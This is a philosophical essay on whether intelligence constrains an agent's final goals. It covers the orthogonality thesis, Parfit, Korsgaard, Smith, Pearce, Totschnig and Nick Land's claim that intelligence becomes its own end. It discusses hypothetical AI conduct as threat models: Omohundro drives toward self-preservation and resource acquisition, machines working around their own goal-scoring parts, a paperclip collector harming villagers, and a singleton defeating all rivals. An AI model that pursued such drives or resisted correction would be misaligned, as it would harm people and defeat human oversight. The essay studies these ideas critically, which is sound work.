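The fourth step has a worse problem. Suppose Nora wants above all to see her sister, knows she can only catch the train there by taxi, and stays in bed. She has no false beliefs, so by the fourth step nothing she does is contrary to reason. Hume seems to have accepted this, since he said that actions can't be contrary to reason either. But most people who call themselves Humeans think Nora is irrational, and so do decision theorists. Decision theorists also criticise circular preferences that involve no false belief. Both groups have to say that reason covers only whether our beliefs are true and whether our attitudes fit together. This position is consistent, but the fact that desires can't be false no longer supports it.

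### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is easier to defend than Hume's claim about goals. It holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to two axes of a graph at right angles, along which a point can move independently. Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

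The thesis differs from Hume's view in two ways. It concerns which minds could exist, and doesn't imply that all their goals are equally justified. It is also about intelligence, not rationality. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and some philosophers think rationality requires more than that. So the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. Suppose some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can move people without a desire. A very intelligent mind might never form those beliefs, or might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

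Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that wants to be an idiot won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. For the rest, he offers a thought experiment:

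1. AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, pursues any utility function we give it about as well as any agent could.
2. Suppose we give AIXI a goal G and have it design an agent that could exist in the real world and would achieve G.
3. AIXI would design the most effective agent possible.
4. So a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist in the real world.

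The last step doesn't strictly follow. If something prevented real minds from combining intelligence with G, the best agent AIXI could design might be a stupid one. Armstrong uses the case mainly to show how much a critic has to claim. Anyone who denies the thesis must name a goal G for which AIXI couldn't design an intelligent agent, a society couldn't do so in a million years of trying, and no training or evolution could produce one. Nobody seems to have named such a goal.

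He also gives an example closer to ordinary life. With a gun to their heads, people will work hard at almost anything, from filling in forms to walking dogs, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. We could put the worker and the gunman inside one machine, where a simple part checks progress towards the goal and punishes the rest for falling short. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about AI alignment, replaces the gun with money. If aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions and find them no harder.

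Arbital argues that an intelligent paperclip collector will do open-ended research as a means if that is a good way to get more paperclips, because it can work this out as well as any critic can. This is a reply to critics who might object that we would do better than the collector because our curiosity leads to discoveries that nobody was looking for.

The opposite view is that all highly intelligent minds would converge on a few goals. Armstrong objects that this would have to happen even when the designers were trying to prevent it. Designers who wanted paperclips would do everything they could to stop their machine from coming to want something else, and the critic must say that they would nearly always fail. He also thinks the idea owes its appeal to its wording. "All rational beings would share a morality" sounds plausible, while "all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the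 same task" sounds absurd. (The philosopher Nick Land rejects the thesis because he thinks selection favours minds that value intelligence itself, and Jessica Taylor defends a view in between.)

The case for the orthogonality thesis seems strong, but it shows only that a highly intelligent paperclip collector is possible. Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether the collector would be fully rational.

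### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, invented a man whose goals seem irrational even though he reasons perfectly well. The man cares about the quality of his future experiences, with one exception. He is indifferent to anything he may feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be just as real and just as much his own, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. The argument is short:

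1. If rationality required only true beliefs and preferences that fit together, this man could be perfectly rational.
2. He is not perfectly rational.
3. So rationality requires something more.

Bostrom can accept this conclusion because he claims only that such a man could be intelligent, but a Humean has to reject one of the premises.

The first premise is doubtful for the man as Parfit describes him, because when Tuesday arrives he cares about his pain in the normal way. Suppose he is booked in for the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £1 to exchange it for the agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another £1 to change it back, leaving him with his original appointment and £2 less. If he foresees this, he can avoid it only by forgoing the exchange or by paying the hospital to ignore what he says on Tuesday. We could therefore criticise him because his preferences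 on different days conflict, without mentioning what he wants.

In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street defended a more consistent version of the man, whom she called Indy. Richard Chappell describes her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Indy is indifferent to Tuesday's pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Street asks us to imagine his life in detail. When the operation comes, he notices the pain but is not distressed by it, rather like a Buddhist monk detaching himself from the heat of burning coals. He is strange, but it's no longer obvious that he is making a mistake.

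Chappell replies that Indy's pain doesn't feel the same on Tuesdays as it does on other days. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. He may simply prefer to have his pains on days when they won't make him suffer, which is sensible. To test whether Indy is really indifferent to Tuesdays, Chappell offers him two options:

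1. On Tuesday, a machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the first, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's original man.

This is a good objection to the comparison with the monk, which made Indy seem reasonable by making his Tuesdays less unpleasant. But Street can say that an Indy who chooses the first option is still only strange. She defends *constructivism*, which Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, classes as a form of subjectivism. In her constructivism, a fact is a reason for someone if their judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Most people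 who tried to ignore Tuesdays would fail this test, since they also think pain matters because of how it feels. A man who passed would have to be thoroughly odd, with no general concern about pain that conflicted with his attitude to Tuesdays.

So the two sides agree about nearly all real people but disagree about Parfit's imaginary man. Parfit's side can say that the man's preference draws an arbitrary line, as does that of another Parfit character, an altruist who cares only about people within a mile of him. This objection resembles Broome's ban on preferences that no difference between the outcomes could justify. But as with apples at noon and apples at five past, we need to know which differences could justify a preference, and the axioms of decision theory don't settle this, because a utility function that gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays satisfies all of them.

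Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses a more realistic version of the problem, in which a young mountaineer jumps between rocks without a rope and does not care that a fall might leave him in pain for years. Many subjectivists, Street among them, think that only a person's present desires give him reasons, so on their view the mountaineer's future pain gives him no reason to be careful. Parfit considered this a serious fault in subjectivism. David Sobel tried to repair it with a *transfer principle*, on which you have a reason now to help bring something about if you will later have a reason to get it. The principle would apply to Parfit's original man, who will care about his pain when Tuesday comes, but not to Indy, who will not care even then.

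Shemmer objects that the principle is too demanding. Suppose you know that you will one day lose your intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. You see nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract you. It seems odd to say that you must start building the fortune now. He also thinks Sobel's defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that her future concerns should count today, which is the point in dispute. Shemmer thinks they sometimes should, because people often misjudge what they care about and do better with a stable policy towards their future. This seems right for most real mountaineers, but it gives no reason to one who truly doesn't care.

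### From means to ends

In 1997 Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, used the case of someone like Nora in bed against Hume's followers. They accept that people ought to take the means to their ends, and deny that reason has anything to say about the ends. Korsgaard argues that they can't have one without the other:

1. A person can be subject to a requirement only if it is possible for her to violate it.
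2. If a person's end is simply whatever she wants most, and her actions show what she wants most, then she always pursues her end. If Nora stays in bed, staying in bed was her end.
3. So a requirement to take the means to one's ends makes sense only if an end is something a person is committed to, even when she doesn't feel like pursuing it.
4. To be committed to an end in this way is to regard it as worth pursuing.
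5. So the requirement about means depends on norms about ends.

The second step identifies a real difficulty for a formalist, who derives an agent's utilities from its preferences. If preferences are just choices, a formalist can't say that Nora chose against her strongest desire. A psychological realist can, because on that view a desire is a state of mind that usually, but not always, causes certain choices. Similarly, a chess program with a faulty connection can assign its highest score to one move and play another. We can say that it failed to take the means to its end without supposing that it considers checkmate worth pursuing.

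Even if Korsgaard is right that people must regard their ends as worth pursuing, the collector could regard paperclips that way. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that some ends are required, and she gave one in lectures published in 1996. She argued that human beings need reasons because they can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They find these reasons in their sense of who they are, for example as a sister, a doctor or a citizen. But Nora needs such an identity only because she is a human being who has to act for reasons. So if Nora treats any of her reasons as good, according to Korsgaard, she is committed to valuing her own humanity, meaning this capacity to reflect and choose. And because reasons are something people share, she must value humanity in others too.

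Each step of this argument is open to question. Nora couldn't enjoy a concert if she couldn't hear, but it doesn't follow that she must value hearing for its own sake. The step from valuing her own humanity to valuing other people's is even harder to defend. G. A. Cohen described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would feel that he had betrayed himself if he showed mercy to the wrong person. His sense of who he is gives him reasons of the kind Korsgaard describes, including reasons to kill. Korsgaard replied that he would give up the code if he reflected for long enough. But Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants other people to suffer as much as possible, and it is hard to say what he would learn from further reflection. He can admit that his victims value their humanity as he values his own, which is why he can make them suffer so much.

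Street concludes that valuing things commits a person to whatever follows from her own values, but not to any particular values. Korsgaard's argument therefore seems to fail against someone whose values are bad enough, although it may well apply to most people, who already care about being able to justify themselves to others.

### Would fully coherent agents agree?

Michael Smith accepts more of Hume than Korsgaard does. He agrees that every action requires a desire, but in a 1994 book he argued that reason can still criticise desires:

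1. What a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
2. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and the most coherent and unified set of desires.
3. When people argue about what someone has reason to do, they assume that there is a correct answer, which doesn't depend on who is asking.
4. So if there are any reasons of the kind people argue about, all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

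Smith uses "coherent" to mean unified as well as consistent. Suppose Nora wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger who has dropped his shopping. A general desire to help people would explain and justify all three desires, so adding it would make her desires more coherent, much as a scientific theory unifies separate observations. If her general desire excluded people with red hair, she would have a reason to drop the exception. Smith can thus explain what is wrong with Parfit's man. The man's desires would form a simpler whole if he treated Tuesdays like other days.

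But an agent can unify its desires whatever they are to begin with. The collector wants steel paperclips, brass paperclips and very small paperclips, and can unify these desires with a general desire for paperclips. Caligula can unify his desires too. Both become more coherent, but their desires become no more like Nora's. Smith points to the history of moral argument, in which people who once disagreed about slavery or the rights of women came to agree. But those people already shared many concerns before they started arguing, as well as a human upbringing and a human brain, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds with other starting points.

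Smith's conclusion is also conditional. He accepts that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind people argue about. A Humean can agree, deny that they would converge, and conclude that there are only reasons relative to each agent's desires. Smith may be right about what people assume when they argue, but his argument doesn't show that the assumption is true.

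These views disagree about a collector who melts down a village's water pump to make paperclips, knowing exactly what this will do to the villagers:

| View | What is wrong with the collector's reasoning | What the view has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Nothing, if the plan will produce paperclips | That reason covers only beliefs, or only beliefs and how attitudes fit together |
| Street | Nothing, unless the plan conflicts with the collector's other values | That there are no reasons apart from what someone values |
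| Parfit | It ignores a strong reason that it has whatever it wants | That such reasons exist and people can recognise them |
| Korsgaard | It disregards a capacity in the villagers that it must value in itself | That valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's |
| Smith | It has a desire that no fully rational agent would have | That fully rational agents would converge |

None of the last three would by itself establish the third reading, on which a rational mind has *only* the goals that reason requires. Korsgaard thinks reason rules out some ways of spending Saturday but leaves Nora free to choose among the rest, including visiting her sister and staying at home to read. Smith can likewise allow that two fully rational people would agree that someone who likes novels has a reason to read them and someone who doesn't has none.

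### Discovering moral truths

A more direct route from reason to goals goes through knowledge. *Moral realists* think that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks about them, and some of them conclude that a very intelligent mind would become good:

1. There are objective truths about what is worth pursuing.
2. A good enough reasoner would discover them.
3. Anyone who fully understands that something is worth pursuing is moved to pursue it.
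4. So a good enough reasoner would pursue what is really worth pursuing.

They support the second premise by pointing out that a mind clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would have to know calculus, and would surely know that there are no married bachelors. Like moral truths, these truths concern things no one can see or touch, so it would be odd if the mind missed only the moral ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson adds that such a mind would need to master moral philosophy just to deceive people. He grants that it might never use this knowledge to question its own goal, but denies that this is obvious.

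The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because someone who makes a mistake in calculus can usually find a contradiction in her results, while a false view about what is worth pursuing may contain none. One critic compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning leads from wherever we start towards a more coherent position nearby, but there may be several such positions, and nothing shows which is true. On this view, even a moral realist should expect that some excellent reasoners will never find the moral truth.

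Suppose, though, that the collector does find it. The third premise then matters most, and whether it is true seems to depend on what "fully understands" means. If understanding morality means being able to answer every moral question correctly and predict what any philosopher would say, it doesn't obviously bring motivation. Severely depressed people can know that a friend needs them and feel no inclination to get up. If understanding morality also requires being moved by it, the third premise is true by definition, but the second becomes doubtful, because skill at answering questions no longer guarantees understanding.

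Arbital lists replies open to someone who thinks that moral knowledge must motivate everyone who has it. She can say that the collector isn't really intelligent, though it can build structures around stars, or that it doesn't truly understand what is right, though this never makes its predictions worse. The only reply that would contradict the orthogonality thesis is that the collector must have some defect that makes it worse at achieving things, and she would need to identify the defect.

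Hume also noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, without explaining how. People often take him to have shown that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Arbital's argument requires only the weaker claim that some questions, such as whether the sun is shining, can be answered without considering any "ought". "How many paperclips will this plan produce?" and "Which plan will produce the most?" are also questions of this kind. A collector could choose all its actions by answering questions like these. It would never ask what is good, so it wouldn't have a rival view about what is good, and its behaviour gives us no evidence against moral realism.

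Bostrom similarly concedes to moral realists that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, and that a fully rational agent may have to understand them. But a mind could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand such facts. So the argument from moral knowledge might be right about the ideal rational agent and still give no assurance about a powerful machine's goals.

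### Must a rational agent weigh everyone's experience?

The philosopher David Pearce, who has long argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that this faculty is a part of ordinary accuracy. He defended the idea in an online discussion of an introduction to decision theory. The introduction used the example of Jane, who wants a burger, and described her as rational if she chose the option she expected to like best. Pearce objected that Jane was ignoring the cow, which had a much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. His argument can be put as follows:

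1. An ideally rational agent represents the world accurately.
2. The world includes facts about what other beings' experiences are like for them.
3. To represent the cow's terror accurately, Jane would have to know what it is like from the inside.
4. If she knew this, she would give the cow's preference the same weight as an equally strong one of her own.
5. So an ideally rational agent weighs all preferences impartially, according to their strength.

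Pearce compares Jane with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own skin when they see somebody else touched. Two such people would not start a fight. Most of us represent other minds much less accurately, and Pearce thinks evolution has left each of us with the illusion that we are at the centre of things. He considers this a failure of knowledge, like believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

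Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that Jane has no false belief about being special. She predicts the world correctly and then picks the action that leads to the most burgers. A paperclip collector would know everything about a person's inner life that it needed for its predictions, but would not be moved by it, because nothing it learned would be about a future paperclip. Another participant proposed "Cow Satan", who has studied slaughter for centuries, has experienced every detail of it from the cow's perspective, and gives the cow's preference no weight. Pearce replied that Cow Satan is impossible because his description conceals a contradiction, though we may think we can imagine him.

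Pearce needs this reply, but it's hard to find the contradiction. Suppose Jane does feel the cow's terror exactly as the cow feels it. She now has a strong motive to stop her own terror, but she could do this by disconnecting herself from the cow, just as a synaesthete can look away. To be moved on the cow's behalf, she must also care about terror she isn't feeling, and that is the concern for others that the argument was meant to produce.

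The fourth step also includes a rule for combining preferences. Someone who felt the cow's fear and Jane's hunger with perfect accuracy would have two experiences of different strengths, but no rule for adding them up. She might think the strongest preference should always win, or that the worst-off creature comes first. Impartial weighing by strength is one of several rules that fit the same facts, although Pearce says he isn't assuming any moral theory.

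Pearce's best point is an analogy with prudence. A woman who raids her own pension fund also has a poor idea of what it will be like to be old and destitute, and most people would call her irrational. Pearce asks why, if failing to imagine another time is a failure of reason, failing to imagine another creature is not. The analogy should trouble anyone who agrees with Sobel that reasons transfer from the future to the present. A thoroughgoing subjectivist will deny the claim about prudence and say that if the woman knows what poverty is like and truly doesn't care, she is no more irrational than Jane.

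One reader who disagreed with Pearce had tormented ants with a magnifying glass when he was younger and had enjoyed it. He said no fact would change his mind, and he would refuse to have his brain rewired to feel what ants feel. He later granted that it would be irrational to claim his pleasure outweighed the ants' pain if he had no idea how bad their pain was. But he said he could admit that burning them was wrong, still want to do it, and refuse the rewiring. It seemed to him that Pearce was using "rationality" for what other people call morality.

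That diagnosis seems right, except that it makes the dispute sound merely verbal. Pearce is predicting what minds would do if they knew more. The prediction may often be correct for human beings, who do tend to become kinder to animals when they learn what happens to the animals, but it fails as a claim about every possible mind.

Of these views, Pearce's comes closest to the third reading, because an agent that weighed all preferences impartially would have no room for private goals. But if every creature wanted only to satisfy everyone's preferences, there would be nothing to satisfy, and they would be in the same position as the mind whose only goal is to choose effective means to its goal. Pearce's view avoids this problem because cows and people already dislike pain, and they didn't get that dislike from reason.

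### Could an intelligent agent revise its goal?

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent's final goal is fixed unless reason can replace it. The usual argument that it would stay fixed is that a rational agent judges every change by its present goal, and it would be less likely to achieve that goal if it gave it up. In the same way, the mother who could take a pill to stop loving her children judges the pill by the love she has for them now. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the *finality argument*.

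The argument needs qualifications even on its own terms. Bostrom mentions several cases in which an agent would serve its present goal by changing it. The agent might want to become the sort of agent that values compassion, or make itself value keeping promises so that others will trade with it. It might also delete part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter.

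Totschnig thinks the finality argument fails for a deeper reason, which is that it assumes what an agent wants is independent of what it believes. He argues that a mind with a general understanding of the world would interpret its goal in light of that understanding, and might end up doing something its makers never intended. In an example he takes from Steve Petersen, the collector has used up all the paper in the universe, and everyone who might have wanted to clip it together. The bent pieces of wire it is still producing may not be paperclips at all, in which case it should have stopped earlier.

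A more technical definition wouldn't settle the matter permanently. We could specify the alloy and the exact shape in millimetres, but physicists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so the specification depends on a theory of light and time. If that theory turned out to be confused, the collector would have to decide what its goal now meant. People would face the same problem if told to maximise the amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things released.

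This part of the case is convincing, but it threatens the finality argument less than Totschnig suggests. Defenders of the finality argument can reply that the collector still has the same goal and has only learned more about it, as Nora does when she finds that her sister has moved house. This reply works well when the old goal determines how to treat the new discovery, but badly for phlogiston, where the old goal gives no guidance and somebody or something has to choose.

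Totschnig's second, more ambitious argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore examine the goal it had been given and keep it only if it found it valid. People do something similar when they give up a political cause for their families because they have changed their minds about what is valuable. On the opposing view, they can do this only because evolution left them with a muddle of impulses and no settled final goal. Totschnig thinks this is true of some people but not all.

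Totschnig is right that an intelligent agent could ask whether its goal is justified. But as with moral knowledge, the answer need not change what the agent does. A collector that concludes nothing justifies making paperclips will change its behaviour if it also wants its goals to be justified, as many people do. Otherwise it will keep making them. Totschnig says the fear of such a machine is "unfounded", which is far more than his argument supports. He describes a mind that cares about having good grounds for its goals, but gives no reason to think that every general intelligence must be like that.

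The phlogiston case may be the more important one for the ideal rational agent, because it doesn't depend on any wish to be justified. Suppose a mind's only final goal is to maximise phlogiston, and it discovers that there is none. If it keeps strictly to the old meaning, every outcome is equally good, so it becomes indifferent to everything. If it decides that phlogiston was a confused name for something real, such as fuel or the absence of oxygen, it has a goal again, but a different one for each interpretation. The mind made this discovery by reasoning better, and it can also work out which of these meanings its makers would have intended. Whether it should care about their intention is a separate question, which its original goal doesn't settle.

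## The argument that intelligence becomes its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that every final goal will eventually give way except the goal of becoming more intelligent. For example, a mind that wants only phlogiston loses its goal when it learns enough chemistry to know that phlogiston doesn't exist. Land's view is the fourth reading of "a rational mind has no goal beyond rationality". Korsgaard and Smith argue about what reason demands, but Land argues mainly about which minds will come to exist and survive.

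### Land's claim and its restatement

Omohundro pointed out that some of the same means serve very different final goals. A machine can make more paperclips, or cure more diseases, if it keeps running, uses its resources efficiently, acquires more of them and invents new methods. Writers on AI call these shared instrumental goals *Omohundro drives*.

People who accept the orthogonality thesis usually accept the drives as well, and regard them as means. Land regards them as the only real ends. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his original post, which states that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that nature has produced final goals only through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of instrumental ones. (In an edited collection of Land's posts that circulates online, the claim is only that no other final goals *matter*, which is weaker.)

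Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible. Love, loyalty and justice feel like ends, but people may be drawn to them only because this helped their ancestors pass on their genes. Land adds that a search for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, and Pollack objects that Land can't know this. Pollack also thinks that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour.

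In 2026 one of Land's defenders restated the argument in an essay that relies more on competition. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Almost any goal makes it useful to survive, gather resources and think better.
2. When minds compete, those that pursue these things most directly win.
3. A goal stated in old concepts is costly to carry through changes in a mind's picture of the world, so a mind with such a goal falls behind.
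4. Means that keep winning harden into ends, and intelligence is the means that improves all the others.
5. So in the long run the surviving goal is more intelligence.

The author concedes that a paperclip collector could exist, that a superintelligent machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that pure reason can't move a mind that starts with no values at all. The author doesn't expect the winners to be kind to people, and thinks most of the danger in the near future comes from powerful systems that never reflect on their goals. The author denies only that we should expect a highly intelligent collector by default. This claim is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, but it matters a great deal for predicting what machines will do.

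### When a means becomes an end

Philosophers have discussed a similar inference in environmental ethics. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, describes thinkers who, struck by how many valuable things nature produces, conclude that nature as a whole has more than instrumental value. Their critics find it bizarre that being useful could make something valuable for its own sake. The critics seem right that usefulness alone isn't enough, since a ladder is useful to someone picking apples, but that gives him no reason to want ladders once he has the apples.

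Still, people do come to want their means for their own sake, as the miser does with money. But this fact about human psychology is not enough to support Land's argument. Even if every human final goal began as something that helped our ancestors reproduce, those goals now include parental love, music, chess and monastic life, and people pursue many of them at the expense of reproduction. A goal's origin as a means therefore tells us little about what it will become. Land's argument also requires that all these ends are really Omohundro drives, and a monk who gives away his possessions is at least an awkward case for that claim.

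Another defender of Land appealed to the way curiosity seems to increase with intelligence, from a thermostat through a mosquito, a rat and a chimpanzee to a human being. But the animals all share one evolutionary history, in which curiosity benefited creatures that could use what they learned, so the same pattern would appear if curiosity were only a means to other goals.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written at length about Land. One of her examples shows how hard it would be to tell whether a machine wanted intelligence for its own sake or as a means to another goal. A paperclip collector and a machine devoted to human welfare would both want computing power, energy from the Sun and probes to reach other stars. They might agree about nearly everything for a million years and disagree only about what to use these resources for.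 The collector could put off making paperclips until near the end of the universe and work on becoming more intelligent until then. To find out whether it wanted intelligence for its own sake, we would have to offer it a last unit of energy and see whether it proved a theorem or made a paperclip.

Taylor also describes how a machine's goal might really change. Suppose one simple part of the machine scores possible futures and other parts work out how to reach them. If the other parts become much cleverer and the scoring part doesn't, they may find ways around it, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. A believer in orthogonality can accept this and expect early machines' goals to drift, then settle once the machines are clever enough to protect them. Nothing in this account makes intelligence the goal they settle on, so the fourth step still depends on the second and third.

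### Whether competition rewards a love of thinking

Suppose several machines can each increase their resources by 2% a year. After 500 years, a machine that puts everything into growth is about 20,000 times its original size. The table compares three others with it:

| Machine | Spending that brings no growth | Size after 500 years, compared with the one that only grows |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient collector | 1% of its resources each year on paperclips | About 0.7% |
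| Patient collector | Nothing until the competition is over | 100% |
| Lover of thinking | 1% of its resources each year on thinking that doesn't pay | About 0.7% |

The impatient collector shows why Land's argument is attractive, since even a small indulgence is ruinous if it continues for long enough. But the patient collector keeps up with everyone. Competition has selected for patience, and it would do so whatever the patient machine planned to make in the end. (If the competition never ends, the patient collector may never make a paperclip, but it will still want to.)

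The last row is a bigger problem for Land's argument. A machine that wants intelligence for its own sake will keep increasing it even when the extra thinking uses more energy than it brings in. Competition therefore favours a machine that treats intelligence as a means and stops increasing it at that point.

One commenter on the 2026 essay made a similar argument from physics. Thinking uses energy, so selection works against detailed models and long deliberation wherever a creature can do without them. This might be why evolution took so long to produce humans. If available energy is limited, the eventual winners could be "locusts", probes just clever enough to spread between the stars and consume everything they find.

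Others replied that intelligence also brings energy in, and that the most intelligent species on Earth has taken most of the available resources. Taylor expected a mixture, with ants alongside humans, and thought that the winning side in a war between civilisations would need some very intelligent members to plan its strategy. The essay's author answered that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when it helps, not the habit of doing so all the time. This account is sensible, but it makes intelligence a means to other goals again, because a mind that thinks only as hard as its other purposes require doesn't have thinking as its final goal.

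### The cost of keeping an old goal

The third step gives a different reason for expecting the collector to lose. "Paperclip" is an imprecise human word, and as Totschnig pointed out, the collector may have to reinterpret it when its understanding of physics changes. According to the essay, writers who expect a collector to keep its goal assume that this reinterpretation takes no effort.

This work surely takes some resources, but how much depends on how often it comes up. If consulting its definition of a paperclip in every calculation used up 1% of the collector's resources each year, it would end up like the impatient agent. But designing a better solar panel doesn't require a definition of a paperclip. Suppose instead that the collector gives up a year's growth after each scientific revolution to work out what its goal now means. Ten revolutions would put it ten years behind, which at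 2% growth a year makes it about 18% smaller than its rival. The percentage gap then stays the same until the next revolution. That might decide a close contest, though a small head start would make up for it.

The rival mind, which wants "more intelligence", must also turn a rough human phrase into a precise goal. It must decide how much skill at chess counts against skill at carpentry, and whether two equally clever machines are better than one. The mind that wanted only truth had a similar problem when it had to weigh physics against the facial hair of presidents. Land's defender could avoid the problem by defining intelligence as whatever helps a mind to last, but then the goal is really survival, which the locusts also have.

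Gillis (2016) gives the third step a more interesting defence in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. An *ontological crisis* is the problem of carrying values over from one model of reality to another. Most people get through such crises well, and Gillis suggests that this is because they don't have a single fixed utility function. A person has slightly different priorities when making coffee in the morning than when walking home in the evening, and also has rough models of other people's points of view. On this account, the person works through a disturbing discovery separately from each of these perspectives, with more success from some than others, and the answers gradually merge. This lets the person survive a major change in beliefs, though their values may also shift.

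On this view, any machine able to do pioneering science would have to be similarly open to changes in its values. A collector that rigidly valued paperclips would be bad at radical inquiry, and Gillis expects that people would notice the threat in time and destroy it. A collector that could threaten us would first drift to some other goal, possibly a very strange one. Gillis also mentions the idea that a taste for rationality strengthens itself until the desire to understand has replaced every other desire, and asks whether every other kind of rationality is unstable.

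Understanding has one advantage as a goal. The discovery that phlogiston doesn't exist ruins a phlogiston maximiser's goal, but it is a success for a mind that wanted to understand combustion. Most goals, however, are less vulnerable to discoveries like this. In physical terms, Nora's sister is a cloud of particles with no exact boundary, and Nora can learn this without caring about her any less, because she can still pick out her sister in the ordinary way. Gillis plausibly explains how human beings cope with such discoveries, but gives little reason to think that no other design could. A machine might, for example, define its goal roughly and revise the definition only when a decision depended on it.

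The 2026 essay also uses human beings as evidence. An observer on another planet who saw a rocket launch wouldn't guess that its builders descended from apes looking for food and mates. A sceptic can say that the rocket is a very expensive display of status, like a peacock's tail. The author accepts this and replies that it supports the argument, because a desire for status combined with general intelligence has led to space travel and pure mathematics. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as minds improve, but much weaker evidence that they all broaden towards the same thing, because humans have also used their intelligence to build casinos.

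### A winner with no rivals

All of this assumes that the competition continues. But a machine with a foolish goal might grow so fast that it defeats everyone else and prevents new rivals from appearing, a possibility the essay calls "the real crux". Bostrom calls a single power in charge of everything a *singleton*.

The author replies that a singleton would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. That is true, but it shows only that the singleton must keep using intelligence as a means. It no longer has rivals who could punish it for wanting paperclips. An agreement could have the same effect even without a singleton. A critic of Land observed that a world government could in principle decide where the future goes, just as an immune system can be good enough to hold off infection.

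There are two better reasons for doubt. Parts of a singleton that are light years apart can't communicate quickly, so they may diverge and begin to compete. The author also thinks that a machine reflective enough to conquer the world would have to notice that its goal is an accident of its training. But it could notice this and still keep the goal, just as people still eat sugar when they know they like it because their ancestors needed calories.

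### Gandhi's pill

Land has another argument, which doesn't depend on who wins. In a familiar thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can see that taking it would lead to deaths, which he opposes. Land thinks this makes the choice too easy, since Gandhi knows in advance how his values would change. He imagines instead a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take it the *will-to-think*. He asks whether there is anything we trust above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and thinks that any answer but "no" is "self-destructively contradictory", because anyone who argues against trusting thought has to trust thought to make the argument.

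One critic objected that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. The argument about trust also overlooks whether the adviser shares your goals. A grandmaster knows chess very well, but you shouldn't let her choose your moves if she may be playing for your opponent. Good's theorem on free information doesn't help Land here, because it assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same after it learns the answer.

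Suppose Gandhi thinks he has a 40% chance of achieving his present aims without the pill and a 90% chance with it, if he still has those aims afterwards. If he loses them, he expects to achieve nothing he now cares about. He should take the pill if he thinks the chance of keeping his aims is above about 44%, since 0.9 × 0.44 is roughly 0.4. He trusts his reasoning completely in working this out, but he may still conclude that he should refuse.

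He might take the pill at worse odds if he also wanted to have whatever values he would reach by thinking harder. Many people do want this, and Taylor says she would take the pill. For them, the will-to-think is a desire like any other, and they have to decide how much to risk for it.

Land answers the deadlock by asking which side will win, and he expects it to be the side that thinks without limits. Even if this prediction is correct, we learn nothing from it about what is rational. In Broome's imagined world, people who believe whatever comes into their heads do better than careful reasoners. They may have good reason to carry on, but their success doesn't make their beliefs fit the evidence any better. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) attacks Land along these lines in deliberately rude terms, and treats him as having made his position immune to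 reasons.

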